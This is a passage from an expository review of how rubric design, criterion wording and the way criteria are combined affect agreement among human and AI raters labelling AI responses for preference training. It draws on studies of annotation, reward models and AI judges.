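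Suppose a precise criterion takes 40 extra hours to write but saves raters 15 seconds per label. The raters will have saved those 40 hours after 9,600 labels. A developer who needs 100,000 labels on medical questions should probably write the precise criterion, while one who needs 300 labels on wedding speeches should probably rely on the raters' judgment. These figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out the harm from wrong labels, which could outweigh the time saved if the precise criterion is a bad one.

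Kaplow also distinguished precision from simplicity. A rule can contain many exceptions, and a judge can apply a standard by looking at only one or two facts. Over-inclusion is therefore mainly a fault of simple rules. A longer rule can avoid it, but raters then have to learn and remember the exceptions.

### Vague thresholds and partly met criteria

Suppose the criterion is "the response must be concise", and a user asks how to restart a router. One response says in 15 words to unplug it, wait and plug it back in. The other takes 90 words and also explains which lights should come on and what to do if they don't. A rater who compares the longer response with the shortest possible answer will fail it, but one who looks for wasted sentences may find none and pass it.

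Both raters are using "concise" in an ordinary sense, so asking them to be more literal won't make them agree. Context gives them more to consider, such as whether the user is in a hurry or has already tried the obvious steps, but it doesn't set a cut-off. A 50-word limit would settle the disagreement because raters could count the words, but it would also fail a 60-word answer that used the extra words to warn that restarting the router will disconnect a medical alarm.

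A finer scale does not solve the problem either. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, reports that finer scales are associated with more variation than two-way labels. This is partly because people have more ways to differ on five grades than on two.

Many criteria also leave unclear how to grade a response that only partly meets them. Suppose a criterion requires a response to list a drug's common side effects, and the response lists four of the five. A strict rater fails it, while a lenient one passes it because the user has learned most of what matters. Lists of examples cause a similar problem. If the criterion reads "mentions side effects such as nausea and dizziness", some raters will insist on both, although "such as" normally introduces examples.

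The choice between strict and lenient scoring can reverse a preference label. Suppose response A fully meets three of five criteria and partly meets the other two, while response B fully meets four and misses one. Lenient raters score A ahead by 5 to 4, and strict raters score B ahead by 4 to 3. Giving half marks for partly met criteria would produce a tie.

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) compared human experts with AI judges on criteria of this kind. They trained a language model to write research plans, then recruited 25 machine-learning experts to compare its plans with the original model's for 100 research goals. Three experts assessed both plans for each goal and checked them against ten criteria, which another language model had drawn from a published paper.

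Each of the three AI judges agreed with 89% to 98% of the expert majority's verdicts that a plan failed a criterion, but with only 22% to 49% of its verdicts that a plan met one. The expert majority and the AI majority agreed on 45% of the criteria for the trained model's plans, with a kappa of 0.14. These figures imply that the experts marked about 84 of every 100 criteria as met, and the AI judges about 30.

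Goel and colleagues think the gap probably comes from a difference over partial fulfilment. The experts generally passed a criterion if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. But the gap may owe as much to the study's standard instructions for AI judges as to any tendency of the models. Under those instructions, a criterion was met only if the relevant part of the plan violated none of seven guidelines, which covered matters such as detail, justification and cost. A plan could therefore contain the required feature and still fail because it was too expensive. The instructions were lenient about the meaning of "such as", allowing a plan to use different examples from those listed.

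Despite the gap, both groups passed more criteria for the trained model's plans than for the original model's. The experts passed 79.8% and 73.8%, and the AI judges passed roughly 30% and 25%, again estimated from their agreement with the experts. A rater who is equally strict with two responses can still rank them correctly. Strictness can lead to a wrong ranking in pairs like A and B above, where only one response earns many partial passes.

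### Absent purposes and missing facts

Lon Fuller, an American critic of Hart, replied to the park example in 1958 by imagining a military truck mounted in the park as a war memorial. A truck is plainly a vehicle, yet a rule meant to keep traffic out gives little reason to exclude a monument. Fuller argued that officials have to ask what a rule is for even when its words seem clear.

The nurse's case is like Fuller's truck. Raters can easily see that the precise answer lacks a referral. They disagree only about whether that should count against it, so clearer wording for "consulting a doctor" would not help them.

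The same thing can happen with a criterion unrelated to safety. Suppose a rubric requires responses to explain technical terms, and a statistician asks how to choose between two named regression methods. Response A explains what regression is before discussing the choice, while response B discusses only the choice. A literal reading favors A. A rater who thinks the criterion is meant to help people who don't know the terms will prefer B. Another may think it is meant to make answers readable by anyone the user forwards them to, and will prefer A. Both raters considered the criterion's purpose, but they disagree about what it is because the rubric doesn't state it.

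A serious argument for literal reading is that if raters may set a criterion aside whenever they think its purpose does not apply, the developer cannot tell from the labels whether a rater used good judgement or forgot the criterion. Raters who read the criterion literally at least make the same mistake each time, so a developer who examines their labels is more likely to find it.

Sometimes raters agree on a criterion's purpose but lack a fact they need to apply it. Suppose a user asks how much protein to eat each day, and the criterion is "the advice must be safe for this user". Response A gives the usual figure for healthy adults. Response B first asks about the user's weight and any kidney disease. Raters who picture a healthy 25-year-old will find A safe and more useful, while those who picture an older patient will prefer B. A literal reading doesn't avoid the problem, because the criterion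 refers to the user.

Even experts cannot make up for missing context. The physicians who applied HealthBench's criteria were much more likely to disagree when a request lacked context, and lawyers have had similar trouble. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) asked two experts in human-rights law to read 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The experts predicted the outcome for each article of the European Convention on Human Rights that an applicant said had been breached, and marked the passages that supported their prediction.

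Kappa for the marked words averaged only 0.24 across the 76 combinations of case and article, and never exceeded 0.56. The experts had practised on ten other cases and helped refine the guidelines, so Xu and colleagues expected carelessness to play little part. They traced the disagreement mainly to missing legal context. For example, the experts had not been told which complaint in a case was the main one, or which part of a long article the applicant was relying on. The study had only two raters, and marking passages in a court case is a different task from comparing AI responses. But it illustrates how two trained people with the same instructions can fill in missing context differently.

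### Wording satisfied only on the surface

A response can also contain the right words without doing what they describe. Suppose a criterion requires more than one point of view, and a user asks whether a city should ban cars from its centre. The response opens with "there are strong arguments on both sides" and then argues for the ban over five paragraphs. A rater looking for an acknowledgement of other views will pass it, but one who checks whether it tells the user anything about the case against a ban will fail it.

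Goel and colleagues instructed their AI judges that a plan must not claim to have handled something without handling it. Raters can apply such an instruction to the car ban by reading the response. If a response falsely claimed that its figures were adjusted for inflation, raters would have to check the figures, which is much harder. Anthropic's crowdworkers faced a similar problem when they preferred responses with links that didn't work.

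Raters can read a criterion literally without choosing to. They may understand that a source is supposed to support a claim, but if they have three minutes and no access to the source, they can only check whether the response includes one. Telling them to consider the criterion's purpose would achieve little unless they also had the time and means to apply it.

### Judging features and judging violations

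Even with the same criterion, raters may answer differently depending on whether the developer asks about a feature of the item or about the rule. A feature label records whether something named in a rule is present, while a violation label records whether the item breaks the rule. If any of three features counts as a violation, the violation label follows from the feature labels, so the two kinds of label should agree. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether they do.

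The researchers wrote four simple codes based on real ones. An object broke a code if it had any of the three features listed.

| Setting | Features that break the code | Average gap between the two kinds of label |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing at work or school | High skin exposure; text or images on the clothing; short shorts or a short skirt | About 10 percentage points |
| School meals | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | About 20 percentage points |
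| Dogs in apartments | Large; not well groomed; aggressive appearance | About 20 percentage points |
| Forum comments | Negative comments about personal characteristics such as race or religion; threats; obscene language | About 10 percentage points |

Each setting had 2,000 objects, photographs in the first three and short texts in the fourth. The researchers recruited 3,373 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. For each object, 20 people answered yes or no to whether it had each of the three features, without seeing the code, and the researchers counted any yes as a violation. Another 20 read the code, judged whether the object broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

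The gaps in the table are mean absolute differences. For each object, the researchers calculated the share of people whose answers amounted to a violation under each condition, then took the difference between the two shares, ignoring its sign. If 60% of feature labels and 40% of violation labels counted against a meal, that meal contributed 20 points to the average. In most cases, the share was higher among people asked about features. When the researchers kept the sign, the average gap was still 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs, but less than 8 for clothing and comments.

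Combining the answers could have caused part of this gap. If people wrongly say yes to each of three absent features 5% of the time, independently, about 14% of harmless objects will get at least one yes. But this cannot explain all of it, because the people who judged violations also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often.

The difference between the two groups' answers was statistically significant for 37.8% of meals, and for 63.3% of the meals on which people had disagreed noticeably about the features. For comments, the overall share was only 3.5%.

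People who knew the code also knew what the judgement was for, which might have changed how they saw a short skirt or a large dog. To test this, Balagopalan and colleagues ran a third condition in which people answered the feature questions after learning the purpose, such as deciding whether the clothes could be worn at an office or school. The gap remained in all four settings. For meals and dogs, the added context made no significant difference to the feature labels on average. For comments, it increased the share of items with a significant difference from about 4% to 10%.

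The researchers suggest that people gave the benefit of the doubt when a yes would mean finding someone at fault, because a mistake about a violation may harm a person, whereas a mistake about a feature misdescribes an object. They did not test this explanation directly, but they ruled out two simpler ones. Asking about "compliance" instead of "violation" made no significant difference, and neither did asking for the features before the verdict.

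The difference also affected models trained on the labels. The researchers trained image and text classifiers on either feature labels or violation labels, then tested them against violation labels for new objects. The classifiers trained on feature labels were less accurate and predicted more violations where there were none. On average, they lost as much accuracy as they would have from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, switching a small model from feature labels to violation labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while using a larger model with the feature labels improved it by 2.1%. Results for comments varied considerably between training runs, so the exact figures matter less than the direction of the effect.

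The test favoured models trained on violation labels, because it used violation labels as the correct answers. Balagopalan and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a system meant to reproduce human verdicts should learn from human verdicts. The argument is reasonable, but it does not show that the verdicts were valid. Someone who wrote "no large dogs" and meant it might say the people judging violations were too lenient. The researchers also selected objects that could arguably have at least one of the features, so borderline cases were probably more common than in everyday use.

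The study used photographs and forum comments rather than AI responses, and its models were classifiers rather than reward models. It still raises a question about checklists, which often consist of questions about features, with software turning the answers into a verdict. Nearly every rater would agree that the precise answer to the nurse lacks a referral, but fewer might say that it breaks a rule about safe medical advice. In a comparison of two responses, extra violations would change the label only if one response received more of them than the other, and the study did not measure that.

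Balagopalan and colleagues call feature labels "descriptive" and violation labels "normative". Röttger and colleagues had already used "descriptive" for guidelines that invite raters' own opinions. The two distinctions are separate, so raters following a prescriptive rubric can give either feature or violation labels. For example, they might judge whether a dog is "large", which the rubric defines as over 25 kilograms, or whether it breaks the building's rules.

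### Why raters of AI responses disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied human disagreement about AI responses using the individual labels behind two existing datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five people gave each response in about 12,000 pairs a score from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from these scores.

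A pair counted as split if people preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were split, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

The researchers then read samples of the split pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so each column adds up to more than 100%.

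| Likely cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors, including invented facts | 14% | 24% |
| One refusal compared with another | 20% | 0% |
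| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Answer compared with a refusal | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal because the model lacks an ability | 4% | 4% |

Length was the most common cause in both datasets. In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the responses ran to 356 and 53 words. Either length could suit somebody, which is the same problem as with "concise". The unclear requests often lacked facts or instructions. A user who told the model to pretend to be a database server might have wanted a description of one or a simulated command line to type into.

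Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement came from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. Their evidence supports this only in part. Three of the researchers independently classified the causes of disagreement in 50 fresh pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately well (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). But they inferred the causes from the prompts and responses, without asking the raters. Some of the disagreements may also have been chance. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

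Whether a preference about length is a mistake also depends on whether the guidelines were prescriptive. If the developer had asked for the shortest answer that resolves the question, at least one side in the disagreement over the necklace example would have misapplied that instruction or found it unclear.

### How reward models scored split pairs

A reward model that had learned where people disagree would give similar scores to two responses when people were split over which was better. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset, some on the majority label for each pair and others on every individual label. They tested the models on 500 held-out examples.

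One model, trained on averaged scores from HelpSteer2, scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when people agreed on which was better, and 0.86 apart when most people called the pair a tie. The average gap was 1.22 when people were split, and 1.34 when they had strongly preferred opposite responses, which is closer to the gap for agreement than for ties. Bradley-Terry models, including those trained on every label, showed the same general pattern.

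They also tested whether a small gap between the rewards could identify the strongly split pairs. The Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Keeping the dissenting labels made no clear difference, even though, under the formula, divided votes should produce a smaller gap. This may be because the model has to predict from the text alone which new pairs will divide people, and a single score for each response leaves little room to represent that.

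The researchers' alternative reward model predicts both an average reward and a variance, which represents how much people's judgements of the response vary. It was better than the standard models at identifying pairs on which people were strongly split, scoring 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and about as accurate at predicting individual preferences. The scores are modest, but a developer could use the variance to find pairs that need a clearer criterion or more information about the user.

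AI judges were no better at recognising splits in MultiPref. Given a common prompt for comparing two responses, an AI judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs that split people and 73.1% of the pairs on which they agreed. In HelpSteer2, the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%. When two refusals divided human raters and only one encouraged the user to seek professional help, the judge preferred that refusal 77% of the time and the other 12%. In a separate test on ambiguous requests, an AI judge's average score was 8.48 out of 10 for responses that covered several interpretations and 6.94 for responses that asked the user for clarification.

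## What raters do when criteria conflict or do not apply

In the nurse's case, changing the points for each criterion reversed the label even though the raters agreed on every answer. If a rubric has no points, raters know what to look for, but not what to do when one criterion favours response A and another favours B.

### From separate criteria to one label

Response A does better on the nurse's criteria 1 (states the maximum dose) and 2 (names patients who need a lower limit), while response B does better on criterion 3 (advises consulting a doctor). The label depends on how a rater combines the three criteria.

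| Way of combining the criteria | Outcome | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Two criteria to one | A |
| Weights of 1, 1 and 3 | 2 points to 3 | B |
| Priority list headed by criterion 1 or 2 | The top criterion decides | A |
| Priority list headed by criterion 3 | The top criterion decides | B |
| Overall judgement | The rater decides what matters most | A or B |

A rater could use any of these methods without misreading a criterion. If the developer hasn't chosen one, each rater has to.

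*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general test: a label is supported only if the same response wins under every set of weights the rubric allows. In the nurse's case, A wins whenever criterion 3 has less than half the total weight, and B wins whenever it has more. A rubric without weights allows weights of both kinds, so it supports neither label. Under a stricter version, the Pareto rule, a response wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none.

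Majority vote gives every criterion equal weight, so the result depends on how the rubric's author divided the criteria. Merging criteria 1 and 2 into "gives complete dosing information" would turn A's two-to-one win into a tie. Criteria with different names can also capture the same impression. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 90 responses from HelpSteer2, where the "correctness" criterion asks for a fact check. The correctness scores had a correlation of 0.94 with overall helpfulness. A vote that included both would count nearly the same judgement twice.

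### Consensus, conflict and indifference

Buyl and colleagues measured how often principles conflict in real preference data. They take each principle separately and ask whether it favours the first response, the second or neither. Every pair of responses then falls into one of three cases:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours a response, and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** at least one principle favours each response.
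- **Indifference:** no principle favours either response.

They use these cases to define two measures of a rater's choices. *Arbitrariness* is the share of consensus pairs on which the rater chose the response that the principles opposed, excluding pairs where the rater had no preference. *Principle supremacy* is how often the rater sides with one principle over another when the two favour different responses, again excluding pairs where the rater had no preference. If the supremacy of "avoid harm" over "be helpful" is 0.8, the supremacy of "be helpful" over "avoid harm" is 0.2. A principle is absolute if the rater sides with it in every such conflict.

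The researchers use these shares to calculate a priority score for each principle, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses. They then apply the same S-shaped function that reward models use to the gap between two scores, which predicts how often the rater will favor one principle over the other.

They applied the measures to human labels for 2,354 pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data and 16,422 from Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. Neither dataset came with a full list of principles, so the researchers used 21 from Collective Constitutional AI, a project in which the public helped write principles for AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which response, if either, better followed each principle.

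The principles conflicted in about 15% to 20% of pairs. In one pair, a user with no work experience wanted to invent some for a CV and get a job as a lawyer. The reply that the human label marked as better asked whether the CV was bad because the user hadn't done the things it claimed. According to GPT-4o, "avoid professional advice" and "prioritize common good" supported that reply, while "be helpful" and "be non-threatening" supported one that offered to fix the CV, so a majority vote would have tied.

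In conflicts like this, the labels in Anthropic's data agreed most often with principles that reject conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, though no principle matched the labels every time. The labels agreed least often with principles that favor helpfulness, obedience and free speech, as one would expect in data about harm.

Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles would probably leave fewer pairs without guidance but create more conflicts, while narrowing the principles would do the reverse. Each of the 21 principles favoured neither response in more than half of the pairs.

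### Whether the human labels were arbitrary

When the principles agreed, human labels contradicted them in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's data. In PKU-SafeRLHF, labels did so in 14.4% of cases for general preferences, 20.0% for helpfulness and 14.0% for safety. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, prefers to describe them as misreading or ignoring the text of the principles.

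But the raters had never seen that text, so they could not have misread it. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Anthropic left out comparisons in which a crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference, so in the comparisons that remained, the crowdworkers did not think they were guessing between near-equals.

The definition of consensus is also easy to meet, because one principle is enough if the other 20 favor neither answer. Suppose GPT-4o rated the two answers to the nurse equally helpful and preferred B only for not acting "as if it is giving official professional advice", one of the 21 principles. B would then be the consensus choice, and a rater who chose A, the precise answer, would count as arbitrary.

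The figures partly measure distance from GPT-4o, because its votes made up the consensus. Its own overall choices, made without seeing the principles, opposed that consensus less than 1% of the time. Two other models that chose the same way opposed it more often in Anthropic's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9.3% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 15.6%. GPT-4o's votes rarely depended on the order of the responses, but they could still have been wrong. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that applying even one principle, such as "reject cruelty", can take discretion.

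Reward models provide some evidence that the human labels followed a pattern. The researchers trained two on Anthropic's data, and their outputs contradicted the consensus in 21.8% and 22.9% of new cases. If people had departed from the principles at random, training should have averaged out much of that randomness. However, the models predicted only about 75% of the human labels correctly, so some of these departures may have been model errors.

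Pan and colleagues ran a more direct test using MultiPref, in which the same raters scored responses on separate criteria and chose between them overall. They picked winners with the Pareto rule, which sets the same condition as Buyl and colleagues' consensus. When they used a rater's own scores, the winner contradicted that rater's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they used the average scores of the other raters, the rate was 28.8%. It rose by a similar amount when they used a single other rater's scores, so averaging was not the cause.

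The raters therefore almost never chose against their own judgments on the criteria. This may slightly overstate their consistency, since someone who already prefers a response may adjust its scores to match. The 28.8% is close to the 28.9% in Anthropic's data only by coincidence, because the responses and criteria were different. But the experiment shows that raters can look arbitrary just because someone else judged the responses on the criteria.

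The 28.9% is best read as disagreement between crowdworkers and GPT-4o's interpretation of principles the crowdworkers had not been given. The crowdworkers may have had reasons for their choices, but the disagreement means that a developer could not use these 21 principles to explain what the labels would teach a model, which was Buyl and colleagues' broader concern.

### AI judges given the same principles

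Researchers can rarely use human data to separate how raters interpret criteria from how they combine them. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) separates the two for AI judges. It builds on the method in *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024), in which a language model proposes principles that might explain existing preference labels, and an AI judge then tries to reproduce the labels using those principles. Clifford and colleagues argue that such a list of principles is "not yet an executable decision rule", because it leaves out how to combine them.

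The researchers tested six models on three preference datasets, using up to 30 principles for each combination of model and dataset. For every pair of responses, a model recorded whether each principle favoured A, favoured B or did not apply. They turned these votes into labels in several ways, including a majority vote and a priority rule that followed the applicable principle with the best record on the training data. They also gave the principles to an AI judge and asked it to pick the better response directly.

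| | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge and majority vote pick the same response | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| AI judge matches the dataset's label | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote matches it | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Priority rule matches it | 60.1% | 62.5% |

With the original principles, the judge and the majority vote agreed on 73.4% of pairs, so changing only how the principles were combined changed the label for more than a quarter of them. This agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.47 if each method picked A about half the time. The judge reproduced more of the labels than the majority vote did, but Clifford and colleagues caution that it could ignore principles, bring in others and settle conflicts by its own preferences. Some of its accuracy may therefore have had little to do with the listed principles.

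The researchers refined the principles by discarding weak ones and having a model rewrite others using examples where they had failed. Many of the new versions contained exceptions. One favoured concrete details about features unless the user had asked for brevity or a simple format. This exception settles the conflict between detail and brevity in advance, so the judge has less to decide. The size of the improvement from 73.4% to 78.4% is uncertain because the margins of error, about four points each, overlap.

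Refinement did less for disagreements about what a single principle meant. When two different models both considered a principle applicable, they favoured the same response 72.2% of the time with the original principles and 73.0% with the refined ones. (These figures follow the paper's detailed results; its introduction gives 73.0% for the original principles.) When one model repeated the task with the original principles, it favoured the same response only 80.5% of the time, so inconsistency within a single model could account for most of the disagreement between models.

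Pan and colleagues tested whether AI judges would leave a conflict unresolved when told to. They gave six models the correct result for each of five criteria, told them to declare every conflict undetermined, and banned majority voting. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the models made no mistakes on pairs without a conflict, but picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts. In 577 instances, a model picked the same response after the researchers swapped the labels A and B, and all of these picks favored the response that won on most criteria.

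Three models with reasoning switched on broke an explicit instruction to hold back only twice in 9,720 judgements, so better models can follow such a rule. Even GPT-6.1-sol failed to state the trade-off behind its choice in 29.8% of 400 conflicts when it assessed the full text of the responses without a rule for trade-offs. Human raters may also count criteria when they have no rule, but these experiments tested only language models.

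### Fixed priorities and weights

The simplest remedy is for the developer to rank the criteria, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT's final evaluation. Whether this makes raters more consistent depends on the pair of responses they are comparing. Suppose two raters each have an independent 10% chance of misjudging any criterion, and every criterion favours one response or the other. The table shows how often their labels would agree.

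| | Criteria split two to one, as for the nurse | All three criteria favour A |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72% | 95% |
| Priority list | 82% | 82% |

Under a priority list, only a mistake about the top criterion can change the label. Each rater gets the intended label 90% of the time, and the two agree in 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of cases. A majority vote is easier to change when the criteria split two to one, because a mistake about either of the two winning criteria normally reverses it. When all three criteria favour the same response, one mistake does not change the result. Weights of 1, 1 and 3 produce the same figures as the priority list because the third criterion outweighs the other two combined, so a developer who chose them as a compromise would unintentionally have created a priority list.

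Ranking the criteria fits a case poorly when a trivial difference on the top criterion overrides a large difference on a lower one, as could happen to the nurse under InstructGPT's order. A milder version uses the lower criteria only to break ties. Annotators for *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, ranked four responses by two primary criteria and used others, such as fluency, safety and verbosity, when responses were similarly helpful. Annotators still have to decide how close responses must be to count as tied.

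Priority lists are also easier than majority votes to write as flowcharts. Clifford and colleagues prove that the size of a decision tree for an exact majority vote grows exponentially with the number of criteria. With 21 yes-or-no criteria, the tree needs at least 1,024 endpoints, while a priority list needs no more than 43, even if some criteria do not apply. A developer who wants raters to follow a flowchart will therefore tend to end up with a priority list. For a majority vote, it is better for raters to answer each question and for software to count the answers.

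Software can apply more moderate weights identically every time, but the weights stay the same for every request unless the developer changes them. A weight on medical referrals that suits a parent with a feverish baby may be far too high for the nurse. Exact weights can also make the developer's judgments look more precise than they are.

Pan and colleagues tried a compromise on HUMAINE, another set of human ratings. They specified only a range of permitted weights and named an output the winner if it won under every weighting in that range. This settled slightly more of the comparisons than the Pareto rule (2.5 percentage points). The additional winners fit the rater's overall choice slightly less well, contradicting it 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for winners under the Pareto rule.

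A developer can also spare raters the trade-off by having them judge each criterion separately. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers check each answer for 14 kinds of harm, then rank two answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer can rank higher for helpfulness and a refusal higher for harmlessness. Crowdworkers agreed on 69.0% of the helpfulness rankings and 66.5% of the harmlessness rankings, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single combined preference.

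Dai and colleagues then handled the conflict during training, by making the language model as helpful as possible while keeping its average predicted harm below a limit. The researchers set that limit, so the trade-off no longer varied from one crowdworker to the next. But a crowdworker who sees a good reason to make an exception has no way to record it.

### Marking a criterion as "does not apply"

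Giving a criterion a priority or weight makes sense only if the criterion belongs in the comparison. Marking the referral criterion as "does not apply" for the nurse improves fit more than any change to the weights, because it removes the conflict without changing the rule for other users.

Letting raters mark a principle as not applicable also gives them another decision to disagree about. In Clifford and colleagues' experiment with the original principles, pairs of different models agreed 82.8% of the time on whether a principle applied, and a single model agreed with itself 87.0% of the time. The instructions told models to use the option only when a principle truly could not apply to either response. A looser instruction might have produced different figures, and human raters might disagree more or less often than the models did.

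The wording of that instruction matters for human raters too. If "does not apply" means that the response contains nothing relevant to a criterion, the referral criterion still applies to the nurse, and A fails it. If it means that the user doesn't need what the criterion requires, a rater can set the referral criterion aside. A developer who wants a contextual reading should specify the second meaning and give examples, because a literal rater will probably assume the first.

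Raters can also use the "does not apply" option to avoid difficult work. *PLLuM*'s annotators could use a code to flag responses they could not rate meaningfully, and could skip ambiguous cases, but the project capped skipping at 40% for ranking and 5% for rating single responses. A cap discourages avoidance, but it can also force annotators who have reached it to label cases that nobody could judge well. Requiring a short reason for each "does not apply" would make misuse easier to spot without forcing a label, but would slow annotation.

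### Sending conflicts to a second rater

If raters record their answer to each criterion, software can identify the pairs where criteria conflict and send only those to a second rater. At the rate of conflict that Buyl and colleagues found, a project with 10,000 pairs would need 1,500 to 2,000 extra judgements, far fewer than the 10,000 needed to label every pair twice. Pan and colleagues similarly recommend giving priority for human review to the pairs that their test leaves undecided.

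Escalation works best when the second rater has the authority to decide what the rubric should mean. Otherwise, a second rater with the same incomplete rubric only adds another opinion, and if the two disagree, the developer needs a third person or a rule for choosing between them. Razeghi recommends recording why one principle overrode another, much as a judge explains a decision. If the senior rater writes that the referral criterion doesn't apply to clinicians asking about drugs they administer, the developer can add the case to the rubric as a worked example. Later raters can then follow it without escalating the same question.

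When senior people decide the conflicted pairs, the labels suit each request better than they would under a fixed priority or weight, because someone considers the request individually. This is slower, and it makes the labels depend on a few people's judgement. Dropping the pairs would take less work, but it would remove the examples from which a reward model could learn how to make the trade-off.

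Escalation also misses a bad criterion that conflicts with no other criterion, such as the referral criterion when it was the only one in the nurse's rubric.

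## Rubric designs tested for agreement between raters

Researchers have to change the rubric and keep everything else the same to find out whether it makes raters more consistent. Few have done this. The clearest example is the hate-speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, who randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20. All three groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful, with different instructions for each group.

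| Question | Further instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

If 20 annotators split 17 to 3 on every post, their agreement would be about 73%. The group with detailed guidelines had a level of agreement between that of a 19-to-1 split and unanimity.

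Detailed guidelines raised agreement, but changing the question made little difference. Annotators given only a short definition and told to apply "the criteria for hate speech" agreed no more often than those asked for their own view. The two groups also did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about, which suggests that people with little instruction fall back on their own opinions. A developer who asks for the "more helpful" response and defines "helpful" in one sentence may therefore be collecting opinions unintentionally.

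A change in how common each label was cannot explain a jump this large. The published figures imply that the more common label made up about 80% of all labels in the two groups with little guidance and 83% in the third, so the agreement expected by chance barely changed.

Röttger and colleagues did not compare the labels with a correct answer, so the high kappa does not show that the labels were valid. The annotators received the detailed guidelines as a package, so the effect of each part is unknown. Their task was also simpler than most preference labelling. They read one short post and answered yes or no, while a rater who compares two AI responses may have to read several hundred words and weigh several qualities.

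Agreement also depends on the choice of posts. Röttger and colleagues point out that annotators can agree very often with minimal guidelines if a dataset contains only clear cases. Guidelines help more with borderline posts, but they can never cover all of them, and annotators need time and sometimes training to apply long ones.

### Choosing the better response overall

In the simplest format, raters choose which of two AI responses they prefer as a whole. Lv, Zhou and colleagues used this format in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) for long research reports written by AI systems. They recruited 16 people with at least a master's degree, and three of them independently compared each of 5,651 pairs.

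The researchers asked the experts to consider whether each report answered the question, how useful and complete it was, and how coherent it was. They set no weights, but ranked these qualities in case they conflicted, with answering the question first and coherence last. Experts could not declare a tie, and had to write down the main reason for each choice.

Before starting, each expert labelled 20 practice pairs and had to match the researchers' labels on at least 80% of them. The researchers encouraged experts to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair and flagged any label made in under three minutes.

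Pairs of experts agreed 71.4% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.428. All three experts picked the same report in 57.8% of comparisons, compared with the 25% expected if they chose at random. Kappa was highest for law and regulation (0.503) and science and technology (0.476), and lowest for daily life (0.371) and the arts (0.348).

These kappas are easier to compare than most because the software randomised which report appeared first, and the overall figures fit an almost even split between the two positions. If each topic was also evenly split, experts agreed on about 75% of the law pairs and 67% of the arts pairs. Lv and colleagues attribute the gap to how easily readers can verify the content. Experts can check a report's claims about a statute, but they may reasonably want different things from an account of a painter's life.

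Despite their training, the experts agreed about as often as InstructGPT's training labellers (72.6%). The training may still have helped, because the experts compared harder pairs. The researchers had kept only the two best reports for each question. However, they also reviewed batches with a kappa below 0.4 and sent rejected pairs back for relabelling, so agreement on the first attempt may have been lower than the published figure.

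Lv and colleagues treat 71.4%, the rate at which two experts agree with each other, as a practical upper limit on how accurately any model trained on these labels could predict them. That limit looks too low because the final labels are majority votes, and a model could in principle predict the majority more often than one expert agrees with another. The share of unanimous comparisons implies that an average expert sided with the majority about 86% of the time, partly because the expert's own vote counted towards it.

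### Scoring separate attributes

A developer can instead ask raters to score each of several attributes, such as accuracy and clarity, and derive the preference from the scores. Researchers often measure agreement on such scores with an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the items rather than from the raters. An ICC of 1 means perfect agreement, and values near or below 0 mean the scores barely distinguish one item from another.

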